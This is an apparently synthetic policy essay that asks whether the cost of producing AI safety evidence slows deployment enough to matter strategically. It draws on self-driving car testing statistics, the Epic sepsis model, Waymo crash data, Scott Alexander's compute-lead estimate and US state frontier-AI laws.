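# Does the Cost of Demonstrating Safety Slow AI Deployment Enough to Matter Strategically?

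## What safety evidence costs, and what it would mean for the cost to matter

Assurance is the testing, documentation, review and monitoring by which one party gives another grounds to trust a system. Engineers have long supplied it for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Firms that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) now supply it too, where a mistake could injure someone or lose a lot of money. The work takes staff, money and time, and people disagree about whether it slows AI deployment enough to give some countries or companies an advantage over others. They disagree partly because they count different things as the cost and partly because they mean different things by "matter".

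Deployment means putting a particular AI system into real use, such as when a hospital starts using a diagnostic tool. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a whole economy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish diffusion from two earlier stages, invention (new AI methods) and innovation (products that use those methods). Most of the safety evidence at issue here comes late in this sequence, so a company can keep training stronger models while a hospital is still checking the last one.

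### Who asks for evidence

Some regulators require evidence of safety before deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out what a maker of self-driving vehicles must do before applying to run a commercial service. The maker must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 miles in each phase for heavy trucks. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Medical device regulators have a comparable requirement called premarket review, in which they check the evidence before a product may be sold.

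Customers also ask for safety evidence. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires a company that supplies Microsoft with AI systems to hire an independent assessor or submit a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The supplier pays for the assessment. The web page for Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program* states that for new suppliers, "work cannot start until this is complete". Microsoft sets these terms as a buyer, regardless of what regulators require of the supplier.

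Insurers began asking for safety evidence more recently. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude them. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard American liability forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have little loss history to help them price the risk, so those that offer cover want other evidence. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, put them through 5,835 technical tests to produce the risk profile its insurers required. The reinsurer Munich Re describes a bank that wanted to use its own AI model to value houses for mortgages. Munich Re reviewed the model before agreeing to pay for errors that a human valuer would not have made.

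Sometimes the request comes from inside the firm. KPMG's *Navigating AI model review* (2026) advises insurance companies to extend their existing internal model reviews to AI and to look for bias, outputs nobody can explain, and drift, the decay of a model's accuracy as conditions change. The banks' version, called model validation, is an independent check that a quantitative model works as intended and that its limits are known. The insurer Chubb tells corporate risk managers to document who owns and governs AI in their firm before they renew their cover, so the insurer's request prompts another inside the firm. At Microsoft, a division's privacy or security staff can ask for an independent assessment of a supplier even when the standard rules don't require one.

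### Making a system safe, and showing that it is

"Safety" here has its engineering meaning, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or hazardous way. Many writers on AI use the word more narrowly, to mean preventing the long-term danger of a hostile superintelligence, so two sides arguing about the cost of safety can be talking about different work.

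The cost of demonstrating safety is the money, staff and time spent producing and reviewing evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It excludes the cost of making the system safe. For a diagnostic tool that misses a disease in older patients, it includes the trial that measures the tool's error rate in each age group but not retraining the tool on better data. Australian officials have to estimate the two costs separately. The *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), classes tests, records and applications as administrative costs, which firms incur "primarily to demonstrate compliance". It classes equipment and staff training as substantive costs, which firms incur to deliver the outcome itself. The categories overlap, since a test that uncovers a fault is also the first step in repairing it.

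The amount of safety evidence needed depends on a threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the idea to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and they complain that nobody has agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI. A stricter threshold makes testing more expensive. If a vehicle has a small probability *p* of failing in each mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without failing is roughly *e*^(−*pn*), which drops below 5 percent once *n* exceeds about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3/*p* miles without a failure. A threshold ten times stricter requires ten times the miles, even if the vehicle already meets it.

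Driving California's 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 17,000 miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer than that, so most of the argument for safety has to come from the written safety case.

### The four parts of the cost

People usually think of the cost of producing evidence, which includes test miles, clinical data, record-keeping and staff time to write it all up. PM&C calculates the labour cost by multiplying hours by an hourly rate, then by the number of times, staff and firms involved. Officials multiply its default wage of A$52.31 an hour by 1.75 for overheads, so a safety file that took 1,000 hours would cost about A$92,000. This wage is an economy-wide average, and machine-learning specialists earn a good deal more.

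Reviewing the file also costs money. In California, the motor vehicle department examines the safety case and may consult "third-party experts", according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). When the applicant pays the reviewer, as Microsoft's suppliers do, the expense appears in the applicant's accounts. When the state does the review, taxpayers bear some of the expense. PM&C excludes fees paid to government from its measure of burden, so an official Australian figure can miss part of what a firm spends on review.

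Waiting costs money even when nobody is working on the application. PM&C counts the time an application takes to complete and the time a regulator takes to decide, but only where the wait keeps a firm from starting. Its example is a product that needs six months for approval. If the firm could have started selling on the day it applied, it lost six months of sales. If it was not ready to sell until the fourth month, it lost two.

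AI developers may face the wait more than once because they keep changing their systems. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists permit changes as a separate burden. Seven kinds of change, even a change in the days of operation, require a modified permit and can add further mileage and paperwork.

Projects never started are the hardest part of the cost to count. A firm that decides a product is not worth the evidence it would need files no application, so there is nothing to count. Official methods mostly leave these projects out. A UK government annex on administrative burdens excludes changes in behaviour and any "cooling effect" of regulation. PM&C excludes opportunities lost for any reason other than delay. The UK government's study of AI regulation, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, warns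 that an analysis limited to compliance costs cannot capture market uncertainty or a disproportionate effect on small firms. The loss could therefore be large even where official figures are low, but low figures are not evidence that it is. Projects dropped because tests showed them to be dangerous should not count towards this loss, since safety evidence is meant to stop them.

### What a firm would have done anyway

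A careful firm tests its product even if nobody requires it to, so only the spending beyond that counts as a burden. PM&C gives the example of a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence, which may add no burden if airports normally put up fences anyway. Similarly, under *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, a US federal regulation, an agency may leave record-keeping out of its burden estimate if it can show that the activity is "usual and customary".

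Estimates of what the European Union's AI Act would cost depend heavily on how many systems it covers and how much of the required work firms already do. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the proposed law would cost more than €30 billion by 2025, assuming it would add 17 percent to all spending on AI. The 17 percent came from a study that another think tank, CEPS, had helped to write for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which its study had assumed to be 10 percent of the total, and that the full 17 percent applied only to a firm doing none of the required work already. CEPS was defending its own study, but it was plainly right on this point. If the requirements apply to a tenth of AI spending, the added cost falls to 1.7 percent of the total,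 and if firms already did half the work (a share chosen here for illustration), it would be 0.85 percent.

The Commission argued that companies have to make their systems accurate anyway in order to sell them. Mueller, who spoke for the critics, told Tech Monitor that if so, there was little need for the law. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' good will. Both sides can be right, because firms differ. A rule costs and changes little at firms that already do the work, but it costs the most and produces new evidence at firms that would have skipped it.

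The right comparison also depends on the question. To measure a regulation's burden, one compares what firms do under it with what they would do without it, which includes meeting any demands their customers and insurers would still make. The total cost of safety evidence includes the cost of meeting those demands too.

### When the cost causes delay

Safety evidence can be expensive to gather without delaying deployment. It causes delay only if it is the binding constraint, the one obstacle whose removal would speed deployment. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to connect an AI tool to patient records, train staff and change routines, and 9 months to gather the safety evidence. If it does both at the same time, dropping the evidence requirement would not speed deployment.

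| How the hospital arranges the work | Integration | Evidence | Tool in use after | Delay due to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 18 months | 9 months | 18 months | none |
| Evidence begins in sequence, after integration | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| Evidence begins 12 months in | 18 months | 9 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| Side by side, with faster integration | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |

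When evidence gathering and integration run at the same time, integration takes longer, so it determines when the hospital can deploy. A regulator who cut the evidence requirement from nine months to three would save the hospital money but no time. When one follows the other, each month spent on either adds a month of delay, so shortening either would help. The bottom row of the table applies if AI makes software easier to install. The evidence requirement is the same in that row, but integration is now short enough that the hospital is waiting for the evidence.

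Whether the work can run in parallel is only partly a matter of choice. Some evidence exists only once the tool is running on the hospital's own records. A cautious board may refuse to pay for integration until it has seen the results. Some rules also fix the order. California requires miles with a safety driver before miles without one, and Microsoft requires the assurance before a new supplier begins. Even then, the requirement may add less delay than it appears to, since a developer of self-driving cars would drive many test miles anyway.

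### Three meanings of "strategically"

Suppose the evidence does add nine months. Whether that matters strategically depends on who is being compared with whom.

Mattering strategically may mean causing a country to fall behind a rival, usually the United States behind China. The relevant measure is then the difference between the two countries' delays. If both ask for the same evidence and it takes equally long to produce in each, neither gains on the other.

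The cost of demonstrating safety may matter strategically because it helps one developer gain on others. Much of this cost is fixed. Because it does not grow with sales, it is a heavier burden for small firms than for the large labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A safety requirement could therefore change which firms remain in the market without changing the national pace of deployment.

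Or it may mean that society gains or loses time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI will advance gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt. In this sense a delay can be a benefit if somebody uses the time, and the benefit is no smaller when every country and company is delayed equally. But delaying a system's use in hospitals or on roads does not by itself delay the training of the next one.

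There are four competing views on how the cost of demonstrating safety affects AI deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that safety strictly limits how fast AI can be deployed wherever errors have serious consequences. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, calls the effect of current AI safety proposals on that race "too small to matter". Munich Re and the startup AIUC (profiled in Fortune, 2025) both sell insurance against AI failures, and both say that assurance makes wary customers buy AI sooner. The consultancy Intellera (2022) warns that high compliance costs could cripple small firms and leave the market to larger ones.

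## The case that safety evidence slows AI a great deal

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, however fast its methods improve, because invention, innovation and diffusion happen at different speeds. Invention can be fast. For example, a game-playing program can practise against itself for a few hours and then beat any human. Innovation, which turns a method into a product, takes longer because developers have to find out how it behaves with real customers or patients. Diffusion takes longest. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

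### Old models in high-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion lags decades behind innovation in areas where errors have serious consequences. For an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old statistical technique that adds up a small number of weighted features. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare on the list, and transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots, don't appear on it.

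Narayanan and Kapoor call safety "a major reason" for the lag in AI adoption. An official can read a regression with ten weights and predict how it will handle an unusual case. Nobody can do that with a model that combines thousands of inputs, so testers must guess which conditions it will face and test those. The model can pass every test and still fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulators often enforce the resulting limit on the speed of adoption, as with medical devices, and they predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

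Safety also slows learning from experience. Developers of self-driving cars improved their software by driving, collecting data and driving again under harder conditions. A game-playing program improves similarly, but it can lose a million games without hurting anyone. The car developers could go only a little further in each round of driving than in the last, and the process took over two decades. Much of that time went into making the cars safe rather than demonstrating that they were safe, although the same test miles often served both purposes.

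### What validation missed in the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. The tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and gave doctors many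 false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In old records that input predicts the diagnosis very well, because the doctor has already made it. On a ward, an alert that depends on the prescription comes too late to help. Epic had also identified sepsis cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but objected that billing codes define sepsis imprecisely and in a way that doesn't matter to patients. Testing on more records would not have exposed either problem, since the extra records would have had the same flaws.

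The example shows that validation is hard, but it fits the rest of the argument badly. The tool that failed was itself a regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic replaced it in 2022 with a more complex model built from many decision trees. The study compared the two at four US health systems, and the complex model did better at every one, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the regression.

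Hospitals adopted both versions without good safety evidence, which in this case let a poor tool spread quickly. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, although nobody had yet published an outside validation of it across several centres. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. Checking need not take much work. The researchers used scores and records from the hospitals' ordinary care and finished the analysis in four weeks.

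### Who wants the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly welcome the speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. In 2026, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's measurements of how much of its work AI now does, and called the remaining human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for staying in control. But their original essay describes as credible the worry that rules for high-risk AI are already so onerous that they could lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

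Critics of the delay point to the harm that continues while a better product waits. If a driverless car is safer than a human driver, each year spent proving it allows crashes that could have been avoided. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes two statistical errors a test can make: passing a dangerous car, and failing to recognise a safe one, which can "needlessly perpetuate the risks posed by human drivers".

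By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had moved some way towards this second concern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, while defenders of existing professions and institutions do the reverse. The researchers want to take both seriously, which they think few people do.

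They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than humans and bans on legal advice from AI. They agree that clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks, could hold back drugs that AI discovers. Although they argued for a strong speed limit, they now want to find out which parts of it are worth keeping, and they ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

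### How many trials it takes

The best support for their argument comes from statistics. The sum behind California's test miles applies to any system: ruling out a failure rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact condition, if one trial has no influence on the next, is that a system with that rate would get through all *n* trials at most one time in 20:

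(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. That is easy for a hospital. The University of Michigan site in Wong and colleagues' study, for example, handled about that many patient visits every 11 days. For one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, the rule requires 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the total required would rise to about 474 million miles.

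Kalra and Paddock used the slightly higher death rate of 2013 and got 275 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if it had failures, as any real fleet would. The table gives these distances and the time 100 cars driving non-stop would take to cover them.

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
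|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is in fact 20 percent lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

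Testing takes billions of miles because it must record enough deaths to estimate the death rate precisely. The margin of error on a count of *x* events, as a share of the count, is about 1.96/√*x*. Reducing it to 20 percent takes 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer takes even more miles, because the two rates being compared are close together. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 215 billion miles if the car were only 5 percent safer.

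Engineers met the problem earlier in aviation and nuclear power. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of once every ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

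All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Epic's data did not resemble real use, so no number of old records could have given hospitals the assurance that the rule of three seems to offer.

### Why an update can void old evidence

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Programmers fix the bugs they find, and Butler and Finelli treat each repaired version as a new program with an unknown failure rate. Testers can restart the count from zero, or they can use the history of repairs to predict the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried the second method on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000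 years of testing.

Machine-learning models make the problem worse. A programmer who fixes one line of ordinary code can often show which functions the change affects. Retraining a neural network changes many of its weights at once, so an update that improves how a car handles roadworks could also change how it treats cyclists. If a developer with 100 cars released a new version every three months, each version would drive about 5.5 million miles before being replaced. Even if no one died in those miles, the developer could rule out only death rates more than about 50 times the rate for human drivers.

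Moving a system to a new site can have the same effect as an update. Epic's newer sepsis model is retrained on each hospital's own patients. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, 13 percent of the patients the model flagged in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25 percent at Emory. Emory's results would therefore be a poor guide to the model's performance at another hospital, and the researchers advise every hospital to run its own validation. If they do, the cost of evidence recurs at each site, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more strongly than the original failure did.

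### What reduces the burden

One way to reduce the burden is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, shortly after the RAND report came out, because seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone. Bishop estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could cover enough miles in a year. This works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths stays roughly the same. A driverless car that avoided every minor bump but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate.

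Staged release gathers evidence from real use while limiting the harm if the system turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a city lets a new fleet of self-driving cars drive its first 4 million miles there. Human drivers would injure about three people over that distance, so a record with no injuries would be decent evidence that the cars are no worse. Even if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would be less than one. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also recommend rules that regulators revise as results come in.

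Developers can also carry evidence over from earlier work. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a reliability researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. The researcher asks instead how much those miles add to the confidence engineers could justify before the car drove.

As a simplified example, suppose a car has either half the human death rate or five times it, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 90 percent sure the car has the lower one. Someone whose design reviews and simulations had already justified 90 percent confidence should now be about 99 percent sure. If engineers then see a 5 percent chance that an update made a safe car dangerous, the 99 percent drops to about 94 percent, which is still far better than starting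 again.

But much depends on the initial confidence, and somebody has to pay for the reviews and simulations that justify it. The mailing-list researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

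When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now covered 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). In September 2026, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

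Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The company says serious crashes fell by 95 percent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

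Outside researchers found a smaller but still large difference. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varied by location, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The choice of comparison also matters, because the institute's human crash rate is about twice the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

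Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to show much about how often its cars cause deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Even a record with no deaths would therefore barely show that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers, let alone better.

Waymo could gather this much evidence only by running a taxi service. If regulators had demanded statistical proof about deaths before it carried its first paying passenger, there would be no service yet. They accepted much less, and even California's 2026 rules for cars require only 100,000 test miles in total and a written safety case. The mathematics shows that certainty about rare failures is impractical to obtain, but how long a product waits depends on how much uncertainty the regulator or customer will tolerate.

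### Other explanations for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of 50 uses shows a correlation between high stakes and old models, which could have other causes. The simplest is that complex models may not work much better on these tasks. Human behaviour is hard to predict, and a regression on a few handpicked features may capture most of what is predictable. An agency would then keep its regression even if nobody asked for safety evidence. The sepsis tool is some evidence for this. The complex model worked better there, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it within three years without waiting for an outside validation across several centres.

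The list also leaves out uses where complex models are well established, such as driving, because it covers only predictions about what individuals will do. Driving mistakes can kill, yet Waymo's cars depend on neural networks.

Liability is harder to separate from safety evidence. A lender or child-protection agency that expects to defend its decisions in court has reason to prefer a model it can explain to a judge. A validation file helps with that defence, so fear of lawsuits is one reason to want safety evidence. But even if a regulator stopped asking for the file, the organisation could still be sued, so it might keep using an older model that is easier to explain.

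Demand may also be weak. A public agency has no competitor to force it to upgrade, and passengers can distrust a car with a good safety record. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, begins a column on the company's safety figures by admitting that anything unmanned is "unnerving". More data might persuade some of these people, but others are reluctant for reasons other than a lack of evidence.

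Organisations are also slow to adopt new technology for reasons other than safety. Factory owners took decades to electrify, but not because they were waiting for safety evidence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that before a new AI capability can have economic effects, someone has to build products, change how organisations work and navigate regulation. A critic of their views accepts, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), that they may be completely right about diffusion, but says that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". If AI spreads slowly even where a mistake would hurt nobody, safety can explain only the extra delay where a mistake would cause harm.

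Nobody has measured that extra delay across the 50 uses. A researcher would need to compare tasks where a complex model offers the same improvement but the stakes differ, or follow one kind of product as the demand for evidence changes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their original essay that more empirical work on the lag and its causes would help. They describe their evidence as "consistent with" very strong safety-related speed limits, but it is also consistent with much weaker ones.

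## The case that the cost is too small to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the use of finished models in hospitals, in courts and on roads. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks at an earlier stage, the training of new models at the large labs, and uses a short calculation to estimate how far safety rules would set those labs back.

### From a thousandth to 2 percent

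Alexander starts with the cost of testing whether a new model could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on publicly available models, and he estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Large labs pay higher salaries, so he assumes testing would cost one of them $25 million. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the low end of that range, testing would add 0.1% to the training cost.

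People who worked at the labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He expects campaigners to ask next for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, and he allows perhaps another 1 percent for those.

He then applies the 2 percent to America's lead over China in compute, the processing power used to train models. He puts that lead at tenfold. If each training run costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys about 2 percent less compute, and the lead falls to 10 / 1.02, or about 9.8.

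Alexander equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years, so the loss can also be expressed in days. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost removes log(1.02) / log(10), or 0.9 percent, of the lead, which is three to six days. The table shows the same calculation for other costs.

| Added to the cost of training | Compute lead that remains | Time lost |
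|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (testing alone) | 9.99-fold | 4 to 8 hours |
| 2 percent (Alexander's total) | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| 100 percent | 5-fold | 110 to 220 days |

Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such requirements. The bottom row shows the result if both are true. His conclusion still holds if only one is true, but he accepts that both together might change the outcome of a close race.

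### Checking the inputs

Alexander's figure for training costs looks high beside older estimates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million and cites a prediction of about $1 billion for the best models trained in 2024 and roughly $10 billion for the generation after. If a run costs $10 billion, $25 million of testing is 0.25 percent of that, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay raises the share to 2.5 percent. If a run costs $1 billion, the share with that allowance is 25 percent. His result therefore depends on training becoming very expensive, although costs have been moving in that direction.

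His figure for testing looks generous. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, estimated what a draft of the EU's AI Act would cost their developers. The draft was the European Parliament's, the most demanding text then under negotiation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counts only work beyond what the labs already did:

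| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34 percent | 0.07 percent |

The share falls because a model with a hundred times the compute needs about 33 times the investment but less than twice the compliance work. That pattern comes from The Future Society's assumptions that five extra people would evaluate the smaller model for three months, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the job by a third. If evaluators have to look for many more dangers in a more capable model, the cost could rise faster.

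The percentage also depends on which total the compliance cost is divided by. The Future Society put the compliance cost for GPT-4 at about €1 million, or 0.22 percent of the €457 million total investment, which includes chips that a developer can use again for its next model. The same €1 million is between 2 and 3 percent of the $41 million estimate for the training run alone.

A newer budget allows a rough check on salaries. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At that rate, Alexander's $25 million would cover about 27 people, several times the size of the team The Future Society had in mind.

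### What the state laws require

Three American states now regulate the developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast of about ten such models by 2026. New York's law does not count a company as a frontier developer if it only uses or builds applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

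California's SB 53 was the first of the three. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and also requires large developers to review the framework every year, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

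| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Annual revenue at which a developer counts as large | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

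All three states also require reports of serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

These duties create no waiting period comparable to premarket review. In New York, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. Complying with all three laws also takes less than three times the work of complying with one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a national standard in practice.

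No state appears to have published an estimate of what its law will cost the labs. Will Rinehart, a critic of the New York bill, had several language models read an earlier version and estimate how many hours of work compliance would take. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each year after. That version included outside audits, which the final law does not. Even at an assumed $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $840,000, or 3 percent of Alexander's $25 million.

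These are guesses by language models, and they vary widely. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applied the method to a proposed federal reporting rule. Three models gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, compared with the official estimate of 333. Still, a critic of the law arrived at a lower direct cost than Alexander allows, so the serious disagreement has to be about indirect costs.

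Developers of general-purpose models can follow a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code contains no cost estimate. It says only that work on the gravest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports.

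### Friction inside the lab

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. He argues that a testing budget reflects the full cost only if evaluators work separately from everyone else, which he thinks never happens. An engineer may wait for a sign-off, for example, or drop an experiment that would need one.

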